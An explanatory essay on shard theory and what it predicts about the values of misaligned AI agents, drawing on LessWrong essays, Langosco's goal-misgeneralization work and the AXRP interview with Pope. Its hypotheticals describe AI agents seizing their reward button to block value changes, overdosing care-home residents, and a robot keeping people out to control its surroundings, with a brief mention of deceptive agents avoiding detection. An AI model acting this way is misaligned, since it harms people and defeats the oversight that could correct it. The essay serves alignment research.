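# What Shard Theory Predicts About the Values of Misaligned AI Agents

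## What is being asked about a misaligned agent's values?

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how systems that learn by trial and reward, such as human brains and artificial neural networks, acquire values. According to the theory, this learning produces many separate dispositions, or shards, each of which influences decisions in some situations and is inactive in others. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith proposed the idea in *Shard Theory* (2022), a sequence of essays on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI risk and rationality. They were arguing against the habit of treating any sufficiently capable AI as pursuing one overriding goal.

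Shard theory matters most in practice for AI systems whose training goes wrong. If a capable system ends up pursuing things its developers never intended, what will those things be? Developers who could answer that would know what to look for before releasing a system and which situations to keep it out of. A "value" here is whatever steers an agent's choices toward some outcomes and away from others, whether or not the agent feels anything.

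### The basic terms

An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns when it senses a wall is a simple agent. An agent's *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. Drivers, for example, take their foot off the accelerator when they see brake lights ahead, though few could write down their whole policy. In a modern AI system, a neural network holds the policy, and training changes the policy by adjusting the network's numerical parameters.

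*Reward* is the number that a training process assigns to behavior and uses to make those adjustments. A biscuit given to a dog for sitting on command plays roughly the same role. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries things, the process scores them, and behavior that scores highly becomes more likely in similar situations. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the process covers and how often each one comes up. For someone who learned to drive only on dry roads in daylight, icy roads are outside the training distribution.

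A *utility function* ranks outcomes. For example, someone choosing a flat might give each one points for light, subtract points for each minute of commuting, and always take the flat with the highest total. That scoring rule is a *compact* utility function, meaning a short, fixed rule that applies in every context. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) distinguishes utility from reward, which are easy to confuse because both are numbers and more of either looks better. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another, whereas reward is an event in training that alters the network. Similarly, giving a dog a biscuit changes its habits, but the biscuit isn't a description of what the dog cares about.

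An agent is *misaligned* when it pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. Suppose a call center manager wants customers' problems solved but pays staff by the number of calls they close, and one employee becomes very good at getting rid of difficult customers. This misalignment comes from a flawed pay scheme, but misalignment can also arise when the reward is exactly right.

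That second possibility is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, something other than what its designers meant to train. Suppose a family teaches its dog to bring in the newspaper from the front step, then moves to a house where the paper lands by the gate. The dog runs and carries as well as ever, but every morning it goes to the step and brings back the doormat. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in a video game. An agent that had always found a coin at the far end of the level kept heading there after the experimenters moved the coin.

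Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and yet its behavior still looks goal-directed. To make "looks goal-directed" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R) \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

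The left-hand sum is the probability of seeing $\tau$ if the system is an optimizing agent, taken over the reward functions $R$ it might be pursuing, with a prior weight $\eta$ on each. The right-hand sum is the corresponding probability if the system is a "device", a policy $d$ that maps situations to actions without optimizing for anything. The definition applies when $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average and reward is low. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to assign each objective the agent might have a probability proportional to $p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$. Langosco and colleagues carry out the calculation explicitly only in a small gridworld. For the video games, they rely on plausible descriptions of what the agent appears to be pursuing.

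Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for this failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn abilities that carry over to new situations, rather than memorize sequences of moves. There must also be a proxy, like the front step for the dog, that correlates with the intended objective in training but not later. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions. The result may be worse than incompetence because, as they point out, an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong objective can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

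*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) gives a wider definition that covers any kind of machine learning. It requires that the system be able to carry out the intended task in the new setting, but that its behavior there fit some other goal. The paper states that the system needs no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue one. This is a sensible way to define an observable failure, but observing one shows only that the agent pursued the wrong thing, not what inside the agent made it do so. A network with a single stored objective and a network with a loose bundle of habits could both run past the coin.

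### Two older pictures of the misaligned agent

One long-standing view is that a reinforcement learner will end up wanting reward. The field's wording encourages this view. Turner opens his essay with a textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and he says he believed the implication himself throughout his doctorate on the subject. If the agent is trying to maximize that signal, a sufficiently clever one will notice that it can do so more directly by taking over whatever issues the reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin would eventually try to take control of the button its trainer presses to reward it. People in the field call this *wireheading*.

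Turner calls such an agent a *reward optimizer* and identifies it by its behavior. When it must choose between reward without the task and the task without reward, it reliably takes the reward. An agent that simply likes binning rubbish would also collect a lot of reward, so high reward alone doesn't make an agent a reward optimizer. In a later essay on "reward hacking", Turner recalls that in 2022 prominent writers predicted disaster because they expected AI to optimize for reward, and that they seemed to treat this expectation as true by the definition of reinforcement learning. This is his own account of a dispute in which he took a side. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but still not the default.

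In the other picture, the agent maximizes something other than reward. Training picks out some proxy more or less by accident, the agent adopts it as a final goal, and everything else becomes a means to it. The usual example is an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Paperclips represent any simple objective that nobody would have chosen, and a real objective might have no everyday name. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, lists this view among the theory's competitors, as the claim that "a single random in-distribution proxy" becomes the learned value. The worry is reasonable, because if complex tasks are full of proxies, as Langosco and colleagues observe, it may be very hard to predict which objective a trained system will have.

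A paperclip maximizer is frightening because of a further argument about means. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a version by Dung, who holds that a misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is a *convergent instrumental goal*, a step that helps with a wide range of objectives. Money is similar, since people with quite different plans all find a use for it.

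Both pictures assume that the agent pursues one thing in every situation, though they disagree about what it is. Shard theory rejects this shared assumption, but that does not by itself refute the argument about means. In a remark included in Turner's essay, Pope says the rubbish-collecting robot would probably want control of the button after all, to prevent anyone from using it to change the robot's values in ways the robot would not endorse. Pope classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. It requires only that the agent cares about something and understands what the button does, which could be true of an agent with many ordinary-looking values as well as one with a single bizarre value.

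### Where shard theory came from

The LessWrong sequence is dated 14 July 2022 and contains twelve essays, most of them by Turner or Pope. Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Udell's overview followed in August and came from a team working on the theory in a training program for alignment researchers. The Alignment Forum's entry on shard theory describes it as a research program on how training variables relate to the values that reinforcement learners acquire. That label fits because shard theory was closer to a set of assumptions and a plan of work than to a finished theory. Udell wrote that it would probably not pan out, but he thought it worth pursuing because the alternatives also had little support.

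"Shard theory" refers to two accounts, the first of which is about people. CHAI's notice *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes it with an example. Seeing a friend smile triggers reward in a person's brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. This forms a "friendship-shard" that nudges the person toward spending time with the friend when the friend is nearby. In Udell's version, genes fix the circuitry that issues reward, while the neocortex starts out more or less random and a lifetime of experience shapes it.

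The second account applies the same reasoning to AI. Developers decide what earns reward, either directly or through a program they write, and the network takes the place of the cortex. Introducing a 2023 interview with Pope on his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. The comparison is attractive because humans are, as Udell notes, the only generally intelligent reinforcement learners anyone has observed.

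Still, shard theory could be wrong about human values and right about AI values, or the reverse. Udell notes that adults seem to get better with age at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years afterward and without fresh punishment. On his version of the theory, the reward circuitry is crude and fixed, so growing wiser should not change what it reinforces, and he admits he has no good explanation. This is a problem for the account of human values, but much less of one for the account of AI, because engineers write the learning rule and can look it up. Conversely, shard theory might describe people perfectly and still mislead us about a machine that learns from different rewards in different surroundings.

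### Three questions in one

The question "What would a misaligned agent value?" combines several questions that can have different answers. One is what its values are about, such as coins, corners of a maze, approval, or the reward signal. Another is how those values are organized. Two people can both care about a tidy house, but one picks up a sock when he notices it, while the other ranks every possible weekend by how tidy the house would be and stops inviting guests because they make a mess. In shard theory, the agent is more like the first person, at least at first. The difference is smaller than this example suggests, because Udell treats shards as the form a utility function takes in a mind too small to represent a full ranking of possible worlds, and he expects shards that negotiate perfectly to behave much like a single maximizer.

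The remaining question is how closely the agent's values resemble human values. Shard theory's definitions leave this open. Udell imagines an agent with some human-value shards among "a lot of other random alien nonsense shards". The proportion of each would depend on training.

Human-like values are also easy to confuse with recognizable or harmless ones. Values are *human-like* if they resemble values people actually have, good or bad. They are *recognizable* if a person could identify them and trace them to the agent's training, whether or not anyone shares them. Values with either or both of these properties can still be harmful.

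A misaligned agent's value can be easy to recognize and still be dangerous. In a hypothetical case, a company trains an agent to run the night shift in a chain of care homes, where it schedules rounds, answers call bells and adjusts sedatives within limits set by a doctor. It earns reward after each night without complaints. In training, those nights were nearly always quiet, and the agent comes to value quiet corridors. Any engineer who read the logs could name that value and explain where it came from. Then the company puts the agent in charge of a home with restless residents, and it endangers them by raising every dose to the permitted maximum and no longer answering the two loudest bells.

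Now suppose the developers had first trained the agent on the written records of human staff, a few of whom made rude residents wait. The agent learns to hold grudges as well as to do the job, so a man who complained about the agent on Monday gets his water last for the rest of the week. Holding a grudge is a very human value. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad question more generally whether human preferences are the right target for AI, since sociopaths and sadists have human preferences too.

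Another version of the agent prefers to start its rounds at prime-numbered minutes. Engineers can't explain this preference, even from the logs. No person shares it, and it doesn't affect the residents' sleep.

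## How does reinforcement learning form a shard?

Pope and Turner explain how a shard forms with the example of a baby who comes to like juice. The baby's inborn reward circuitry responds to sugar, and its cortex still has almost everything to learn. Each step in the example has a counterpart in the training of an artificial network, though critics dispute parts of this account of infancy.

### From a lucky sip to a juice-shard

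Reward teaches little to a learner that doesn't understand its surroundings. The baby comes to understand them through *self-supervised learning*, which means predicting one part of what it observes from the rest and adjusting when the prediction is wrong. Udell suggests that people may do this when they guess what is at the edge of their vision, look directly at it, and are sometimes surprised. Developers train language models in a similar way, by having them predict the next word of a text. Self-supervised learning produces a *world model*, a learned representation of the surroundings and of the effects of actions. Reward alone would build one very slowly, because a baby tastes sugar only a few times a day but can check predictions all day.

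Now suppose the baby is waving its arms, happens to catch hold of a juice pouch and gets the straw into its mouth. The sugar triggers reward, which is followed by *credit assignment*, the step in learning that determines which computations the reward strengthens. The inherited circuits that do this are too simple to pick out only the computations that turned the sight of the pouch into a grab. Udell suggests they might plausibly strengthen everything that ran in the last 30 seconds, except what was already running just before. If the baby also kicked its left foot in that time, the kick is strengthened too. But kicking doesn't cause the next drink, so later rewards won't reliably strengthen it, and Udell expects such accidents to leave tics at most.

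The baby now reflexively grabs a pouch when one is in front of it. Reflexes can also combine. In Udell's version, the baby already reaches for bright red disks because they look like lollipops. One day it cries, and the crying happens to bring a lollipop within reach. The reward that follows strengthens both the crying and the reaching, so the baby begins to learn a routine that works even when no lollipop is in sight. Udell calls these simple reflexes *subshards*, and a typical shard contains many of them.

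The world model makes these routines more flexible. A reflex that responds only to the image of a pouch is useless when the pouch is behind the baby. But once the baby's world model represents the pouch as still being there, the baby can turn around and get juice, and the reward strengthens its tendency to turn around when it believes juice is behind it. After many such occasions, the baby has a set of computations that respond to its concept of juice and steer it toward drinking some, which Pope and Turner call a juice-shard. They expect most shards to be about things in the world model, such as juice, though a few might be about sensations. Whether some could be about reward itself is disputed.

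Udell points out that a network with no internal detector for a concept can't have a shard that responds to it. He leaves open how much the shards share these detectors. If they all use the same ones, the agent has a single world model. If some shards have their own detectors, each of those shards also has its own world model, which guides behavior only while that shard is active.

### The policy-gradient update

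Nobody has read the brain's rule for credit assignment, but engineers write the rule for an artificial agent themselves. Turner's argument about reward concerns *policy-gradient* methods, a widely used family of reinforcement learning algorithms. After the agent acts, these methods change the network by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change to them. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability, under its current weights, of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient of its logarithm, written $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the direction to move that weight to make the action more likely, and how much difference moving it would make.

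The *advantage*, $\hat{A}_t$, is an estimate of how much better the outcome was than the agent could have expected in that situation. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the advantage is zero, nothing changes. Similarly, a waiter who gets his usual tip has no reason to change what he does, but he may well repeat whatever he did just before an unusually large one. The learning rate, $\alpha$, scales the size of the update.

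Reward enters this formula only through the advantage, which scales the change. The formula doesn't give the network the reward as an input or install it as a goal, which is why Turner compares reward to a chisel. The gradient is zero for any weight that had no effect on the action's probability in that situation, so a weight that responds only to cheese doesn't change if no cheese was in view. Learned tendencies therefore become tied to the circumstances in which the agent's actions went well.

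Credit within the network is precise in this sense, but credit over time can be poor. Suppose a robot spins around twice, picks up some rubbish and earns reward. Unless the advantage estimates distinguish the useful step from the useless ones, the update strengthens the spinning too. Many algorithms improve these estimates by training a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. With a critic, the update can strengthen an action that no reward has ever followed, provided the action led to a situation with a higher estimate than the previous one. The critic's mistakes, as well as the reward, may therefore affect what an agent comes to pursue.

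The update also depends on what the network has already learned. Turner gives the example of someone who runs away from wolves and then meets a bear. The easiest lesson to learn is to run from large furry animals, because it extends a habit and a concept the person already has. Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He later broadened this to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, which allows for training to build new computations as well as strengthen old ones.

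### A toy example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agent in a maze must choose between two directions, and it gives each one a score:

$$\text{score}=w_1\times\text{corner}+w_2\times\text{cheese}$$

"Corner" measures how clearly a direction leads to a particular corner of the maze, and "cheese" measures how clearly it leads to cheese. The agent picks the higher-scoring direction more often, with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between the two directions' scores.

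In training, the cheese is always in the corner. For the right direction both features equal 1, and for the wrong direction both equal 0. The weights start at 0, so the agent's first choice is a coin toss. The learning rate and the advantage are both 1, and the agent happens to choose correctly twice. (In a real system the advantage would shrink as the critic learned to expect the reward.)

For this agent, the gradient for each weight is $(1-p)$ times the value of the feature. At the first update $p$ is 0.5, so each weight rises by 0.5. The right direction now scores 1, which makes $p$ about 0.73, so the second update adds about 0.27 to each weight. Both weights are now about 0.77, and the agent goes in the right direction 82% of the time.

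We can't tell from the agent's behavior so far whether it is seeking the corner or the cheese, and the weights don't help because they are equal. Suppose we move the cheese so that one direction leads to the corner and the other leads to cheese some way off, with a signal of only 0.4. The corner direction then scores 0.77 and the cheese direction 0.31, and the agent picks the cheese about 39% of the time. Training has given the agent two influences of equal weight, and which one usually prevails depends on the situation.

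The weights can come out unequal. Suppose the cheese is harder to see throughout training, so its feature is 0.5 while the corner's is still 1. Each update then moves the cheese weight half as far as the corner weight, and after two updates the weights are 0.85 for the corner and 0.42 for the cheese. Even if the experimenter later puts the cheese in plain view, raising its feature to 1, the agent picks it only about 40% of the time.

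The order of events also affects how much the cheese weight grows. If the agent has two successful runs to an empty corner before the cheese appears there, it is already fairly likely to go the right way, so $(1-p)$ is small and the cheese weight grows less. The table compares the three histories, which each include two successful runs with cheese in the corner.

| Training history | Corner weight | Cheese weight | Chance of picking cheese when both signals are 1 |
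|---|---|---|---|
| Both features equally clear | 0.77 | 0.77 | 50% |
| Cheese half as clear | 0.85 | 0.42 | 40% |
| Two runs to an empty corner first | 1.36 | 0.48 | 29% |

In all three histories, every correct choice earned the same reward, so an engineer who knew only the reward rule couldn't have predicted how the agents would differ. Knowing what each agent could see, and when, would have been enough. Real networks are much harder to predict because they learn their own features, and thousands of those features may have correlated with reward.

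### How shards bid for plans

A toddler at breakfast may have several shards active at once, such as one for juice, one for toys and one for attention from adults, but can do only one thing at a time. Pope and Turner describe the shards as making "bids" to a planner, the part of the mind that puts together courses of action. An active juice-shard favors plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, and it may count against other plans. "Bid" is a metaphor for an active computation pushing planning in a direction that has led to juice before.

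Shards learn how to bid the same way they learn everything else, through reinforcement. If remembering the taste of juice has previously led the toddler to get some, reinforcement will strengthen the habit of bringing up that memory at useful moments. We have no reason to expect the juice-shard to bring up the spare pouch in the cupboard if the thought of it has never occurred at such a moment, however well it would work. Bids can also affect thinking, for example by keeping the toddler's mind on one option for longer.

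The lamprey, a jawless fish, seems to choose its actions by a simpler form of bidding. On one account, separate regions of its brain handle fleeing, mating and clinging to rocks, and each region sends a signal whose strength depends on the surroundings and the state of the fish's body. Another part of the brain holds all these behaviors back and releases only the one with the strongest signal. A planner can do better by looking for a plan that suits several shards at once. For instance, the toddler can get both juice and attention by asking an adult to pour the juice.

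Lawrence Chan, who summarized and criticized shard theory in December 2022, found no specific claims about what form bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into one action. The toy example adds the scores, but other ways of combining them would change an agent's behavior. For example, a toddler who strongly likes juice and mildly fears the dog sitting next to it could still go for the juice if the scores are added, but not if the fear shard can veto the plan.

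### Why a shard is neither a subagent nor a utility function

Although shards bid, they can be far simpler than the *subagents* in theories that describe the mind as a committee whose members each have their own utility function. A baby's juice-shard might respond only to one kind of bottle and stay inactive otherwise. By default, a shard does no planning of its own. It also has to be learned, whereas a subagent might be a drive that evolution built in. Turner also resists explaining a mind by putting smaller minds inside it. In his view, shards carry out parts of an algorithm, and any desire belongs to the whole agent.

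The boundary between shards and subagents is blurry in practice. Udell thinks that an adult's larger shards become clever enough to scheme against one another, which makes them much like subagents. Some writers on subagents also include "habitual" ones, which carry out learned strategies without planning but still bid for control. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as an agent. Shard theory is still distinctive because it starts with parts too simple to be agents and tries to explain how agency develops from them.

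The toy agent in the maze adds up points for corner and cheese, but this differs from having a utility function with two terms. A utility function ranks outcomes, so it gives a piece of cheese the same value whether or not the agent can see it clearly. The toy agent gives the same cheese less weight when it is far away, because the points depend on the strength of the signal, which is what the 0.4 in the example measures. If the agent moves closer and the signal rises to 1.5, it picks the cheese about 59% of the time, though nothing about the cheese or the corner has changed.

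People also do this. Udell describes someone who carefully avoids bars but drinks far too much once inside one. Chan describes a baby who keeps switching between an interesting adult and a bottle of juice. With enough effort, one could write a utility function that fits either of them, but it would have to include what the person had seen and when, so it would no longer be the short, fixed rule that makes a utility function useful.

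### What counts as a shard?

Pope and Turner define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". CHAI describes shards as influences on decision-making, and the Alignment Forum's entry on shard theory calls them behavior-steering computations in neural networks. These definitions differ slightly. If an engineer typed the toy agent's two weights in by hand, the agent would behave exactly like the trained one. It would have the same shards by the Forum's definition but none by Pope and Turner's, because no reinforcement produced its weights.

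A bigger problem is that none of these definitions provides a way to find a shard. We can't use them to decide, for example, whether a child who likes apple juice and orange juice has one juice-shard or two. Chan objected that the theory had no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He said he wouldn't know how to find one in a neural network, or even in himself. He urged the theory's proponents to produce a formal model, however simple, and to look for shards in small agents such as the ones Langosco and colleagues trained.

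Without a sharper definition of a shard, the theory is hard to falsify. Almost anything a policy-gradient agent learns is a computation that comes from past reinforcement and is active in some contexts, so saying that the agent has shards rules out very little. A harsher criticism is that shard theory merely renames what many machine learning researchers already assume, that neural networks are bundles of heuristics.

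Defenders can answer that the theory limits *when* a tendency should appear. Shard theory can explain why people become unusually obedient in front of a confident man in a lab coat, since they have learned to defer to people like him. It also implies that people are very unlikely to become obedient around chihuahuas. This answer is fair and shows that the theory has some content. But it works because everyone can already see that a man in a lab coat resembles a doctor and a chihuahua doesn't. For an artificial network, someone would have to specify in advance which situations count as similar, and the definition provides no way to do that.

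Turner accepted that the theory needed more precision, and said he had started his work on a maze-solving network partly to make the idea of a shard more exact. He also argued that informal reasoning can lead to predictions others can check.

*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) puts the idea in more standard terms by distinguishing direct from amortized inference. A direct optimizer works out the best action afresh each time, while an amortized one reuses the results of earlier work. Policy-gradient training produces amortized behavior, and on this reading shards are pieces of it. This helps explain why an agent would repeat what earned reward without calculating how to get more. The essay also raises the question of why this behavior should split into separate shards. In the toy example, it did so only because "corner" and "cheese" were separate features from the start.

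*Operationalizing the definition of a shard* tries to make Pope and Turner's definition concrete enough for a programmer to run. It treats a computation as a direction in the space of a network's weights, meaning a pattern of changes to many weights at once. Researchers already have methods that look for such directions in trained networks. One is attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Lee Sharkey discusses with Filan in episode 41 of AXRP (2025).

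To decide which reinforcement events are similar, the proposal compares the updates they cause. It would collect many updates during training and give them to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and describes each item as a sum of just a few of them:

$$\Delta\theta_k\approx\sum_j c_{kj}\,d_j$$

Here $\Delta\theta_k$ is the $k$-th update, each $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, and $c_{kj}$ is how much of $d_j$ the update contains. Most of the $c_{kj}$ are zero. Two updates are similar if they contain the same direction, and that direction is the shard. An update can belong to several shards at once, as we would expect if one reward can strengthen several tendencies.

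Each update is as long as the network's full list of weights, so storing enough of them takes a great deal of memory. The autoencoder might also be too large to train. The proposal suggests studying only some of the weights, keeping only recent updates, or using a compressed form of autoencoder. Even then, a short dictionary may not describe the updates well. The proposal cites as encouraging a 2025 result by Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on language models produces very sparse updates. Sparse updates don't guarantee a short dictionary, though, because each update could change a different small set of weights. The proposal presents no experiment and ends by suggesting that someone try one.

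Even if the method worked as intended, it could find a different number of shards than the agent's behavior suggests. In the first version of the toy example, both updates raised the two weights by equal amounts, so an autoencoder would find one direction, "corner and cheese together", and count it as one shard. But when the cheese is moved away from the corner, the agent's choices show two separate influences, one toward the cheese and one toward the corner. To find both from the updates, the experimenter would have had to place the cheese away from the corner at least sometimes during training.

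## What would a misaligned agent value, according to shard theory?

Shard theory gives no way to count an agent's shards, but its account of how shards form implies a good deal about what the agent would value. Most of the predictions below come from Pope and Turner's September 2022 essay on human values in the Shard Theory sequence, and from Pope's interview with Filan the next year. Neither source is mainly about misaligned AI, so applying the predictions to it assumes that AI training resembles human learning closely enough for them to carry over.

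### Five predictions

An agent comes to value *reward correlates*, the things that regularly accompanied reward in training. In an agent with a world model, these are mostly things in the world, such as doors or parcels. A correlate can also be indirectly connected to the reward. On AXRP, Pope gives the example of a trainer who makes a sound before each treat until the dog finds the sound itself rewarding.

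An agent may understand what its designers wanted and still value something that was only correlated with it in training. Pope describes language models that already internally represented whether one sentence logically implies another. Researchers trained them further to classify pairs of sentences by that relation. With some training datasets, the models relied instead on whether the two sentences shared many words. They classified the training data perfectly but failed on pairs where word overlap gave the wrong answer. This was a classification task rather than reinforcement learning, but the same thing could happen to an agent that learns from reward.

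Shard theory also predicts that the agent will have many values. Udell argues that if reward comes from many different mixtures of tasks, many different proxies will precede it, and the agent will come to value many of the proxies it can represent. Pope adds that neural networks seem to work like ensembles, in which many partly independent pathways contribute to each output. For example, researchers can swap neighboring middle layers of a language model without doing much damage. This structure is weak evidence that an agent has many values, though, because many pathways can serve one goal.

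Each value should be strongest in situations like those where reward strengthened it. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of someone who wants to stay fit and keeps Oreos out of reach. Pope replied that hiding the Oreos would be pointless if eating them and being fit each had a fixed utility. Hiding them makes sense, he said, if seeing an Oreo activates a shard and the person's other shards lead them to avoid activating it. A misaligned agent might similarly arrange its surroundings to keep some of its shards inactive.

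Filan objected that, as a vegan, he does use an abstract principle to choose what to order from a menu. Pope replied that a context can be a state of mind as well as a sight or a place, and that people may learn to prefer consistency among their moral beliefs. This reply makes the prediction harder to test, because a shard that can respond to a way of thinking could be active almost everywhere.

Pope makes one firm claim about context, that developers won't get useful systems that pursue roughly the same thing in every situation. He mentions a language model that someone had over-trained on a reward for positive sentiment. It apparently turned every conversation to a wedding party, and when it couldn't, it ended the document and started on a wedding party anyway. Nobody would want to use such a model, as Pope says, but training did produce it. His claim is therefore about which systems developers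 would keep, and they might keep one that pursues a single thing less conspicuously.

According to Pope, no simple pattern would fully satisfy human values if someone "tiled" it "across the entire universe". People value many things, and they care less about each further copy of any one. When Filan asked whether this just meant that human values are complex, Pope said it was more than that, since many complex patterns are pointless. He attributes the conclusion to shard theory combined with intuitions from deep learning.

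If this holds for AI too, a misaligned agent would not be a paperclip maximizer. Only part of this claim follows from how shards form. Reinforcement in varied situations gives an agent many values, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will want anything less as it gets more of it. A shard that bids as hard for the millionth parcel as for the first would still fit Pope and Turner's definition. An agent made of such shards might fill the universe with a mixture of five patterns, which would be no better for people than filling it with paperclips.

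Shard theory also predicts that each value can be traced to past reinforcement, as CHAI traces a friendship-shard to friends' smiles. Pope describes an exception in rats. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters injected a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although their experiences with it had all been unpleasant. Pope thinks inherited circuitry had linked the body's need for salt to what the rats had learned about where salt was. An artificial agent has no such circuitry unless engineers build it in, so the prediction is more likely to hold for AI than for animals. Tracing a value after it has formed is much easier than forecasting it.

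### A warehouse robot

To see how these predictions combine, suppose a company trains a robot in simulation to carry parcels from shelves to a loading dock. The robot earns 10 points when it scans a parcel at the dock, loses 5 if it touches a person, and earns 1 for reaching its charger with the battery below 20%. In the simulation, the dock is always at the east door under a yellow lamp, and everyone wears an orange vest. Trolleys sometimes block the aisles. The robot gets no points for moving them, but it delivers sooner when it does.

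Shard theory suggests that the robot would acquire something like these shards:

- one that favors taking parcels to the yellow lamp at the east door, active when the robot is holding a parcel or can see one
- one that counts against any path close to an orange vest, active when a vest is in view
- one that favors going to the charger, active when the battery is low
- one that favors pushing trolleys out of the way, active in a blocked aisle.

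The company then sells the robot to a hospital, where it is supposed to take supplies through the west door to the wards. It stacks boxes against the east door, which is a fire exit with a yellow lamp above it. It keeps well away from a builder in an orange vest but bumps into nurses, who wear blue. It pushes trolleys it finds in the corridor into a side room, including one carrying the defibrillator. When its battery runs low, it leaves whatever it was doing and goes to charge.

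The staff would easily recognize these values, and an engineer with the training records could trace each of them, but someone could still die. A smarter robot could be worse. If it understood that porters cleared the boxes away every morning, its delivery shard might favor plans that kept the porters out, and the robot would then be seeking control over people to keep its parcels under the lamp.

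The list is only a plausible guess, because the same reward schedule might produce different values. The robot might care about the lamp and ignore the door, or care about the scanner's beep instead of either. It might even learn to avoid people in general, in which case the nurses would be safe.

### How to tell the three pictures apart

The robot would behave differently if it were a reward optimizer or had a single arbitrary goal, such as stacking boxes as high as possible. The table lists the differences, with an observation that would help distinguish the three cases.

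| | Shard theory | Reward optimizer | Arbitrary compact goal | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent values | Things that accompanied reward, such as parcels under the lamp | Points | Tall stacks of boxes | Offer points with no delivery, or a delivery with no points |
| How many things it values | Many | One | One | Separate the lamp, door, parcels and vests, and see which still affect its choices |
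| Effect of context | The same outcome attracts it more in some contexts than in others | None, unless the context affects how to get points | None, unless the context affects how to stack boxes | Change what is in view without changing the outcomes or what the robot knows about them |
| Whether one simple pattern is enough | No, other values still matter | Yes, if it keeps producing points | Yes | Supply an unlimited amount of one thing it values |
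| Link to training | Each value has a history of reinforcement | It learned to pursue reward itself | Training picked one proxy more or less by accident | Retrain copies with the lamp away from the dock |

The effect of context is probably the easiest difference to misread. A reward optimizer would also go to its charger when the battery ran low, because a robot with a flat battery earns no reward. Putting an orange vest on an empty chair would be a better test. If the robot knows the chair is empty and still takes a slower route around it, the vest is affecting its choice directly. A robot that cared only about points or only about tall stacks wouldn't take the slower route unless it led to more points or taller stacks.

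We should also write down the proposed compact goal before running the test. Otherwise, someone could always invent a utility function to fit whatever the robot did. Pope makes this point on AXRP with *energy functions*. Researchers can replace a neural network with an explicit optimizer that minimizes a suitable energy function and produces exactly the same outputs. That function isn't about parcels or anything else in the network's world model. According to Pope, we would learn no more about the network's preferences by studying the function than by studying the network's weights.

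### What the theory leaves open

Shard theory doesn't predict whether an agent will be good. Pope says it can't rule out evil, because "some humans are evil" and a theory that ruled this out would be wrong about people. The same learning process produces kind and cruel adults. By itself, the theory also doesn't predict how closely an AI's values will resemble human ones, or whether its shards will eventually merge into a single goal.

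On AXRP, Filan raised a more pessimistic reading with Pope. If values depend on which concepts a system happens to learn and in what order, developers will find them hard to predict and steer. Pope disagreed, mostly for reasons that have little to do with shards. He argued that developers needn't reproduce every human value, so long as the AI wants to remain good. He expects this to be fairly easy to learn because neural networks favor functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, and he thinks a general wish to be good is such a function. In a note added to the transcript, he also cites a study in which image classifiers with different designs learned images in a similar order, which suggests that training is less haphazard than the pessimistic reading assumes.

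The argument from simplicity depends on what one counts as simple. Pope said that a deceptive agent, unlike an honest one, has to keep track of whether people will catch it. Filan answered that an agent trying to do real good has to keep track of where people's ratings are mistaken, which an agent that just does what they rate highly can ignore. Pope accepted that training pushes toward what people rate highly, but he hopes this will generalize well enough to keep the AI from killing everyone. He said shard theory's own contribution is the claim that self-supervised learning combined with reinforcement learning can produce real values, so developers aren't doomed from the start.

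### Sunflowers and pigeons

A theory that can explain any value after the fact predicts nothing. When Filan asked for falsifiable predictions, Pope recalled an example from the essay on human values. Shard theory could explain anxiety around very tall sunflowers only if people had a history of rewards or punishments that connected sunflowers with anxiety. People have no such history, and they aren't in fact anxious around sunflowers.

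Like the chihuahua example, this one rules something out only once someone has specified which situations count as similar. If people *were* afraid of tall sunflowers, a defender of the theory could still explain it by pointing out that large things looming over small children sometimes hurt them. Pope himself calls the example a "retrodiction", since everyone already knew the answer, and he says the same of most of the theory's successes.

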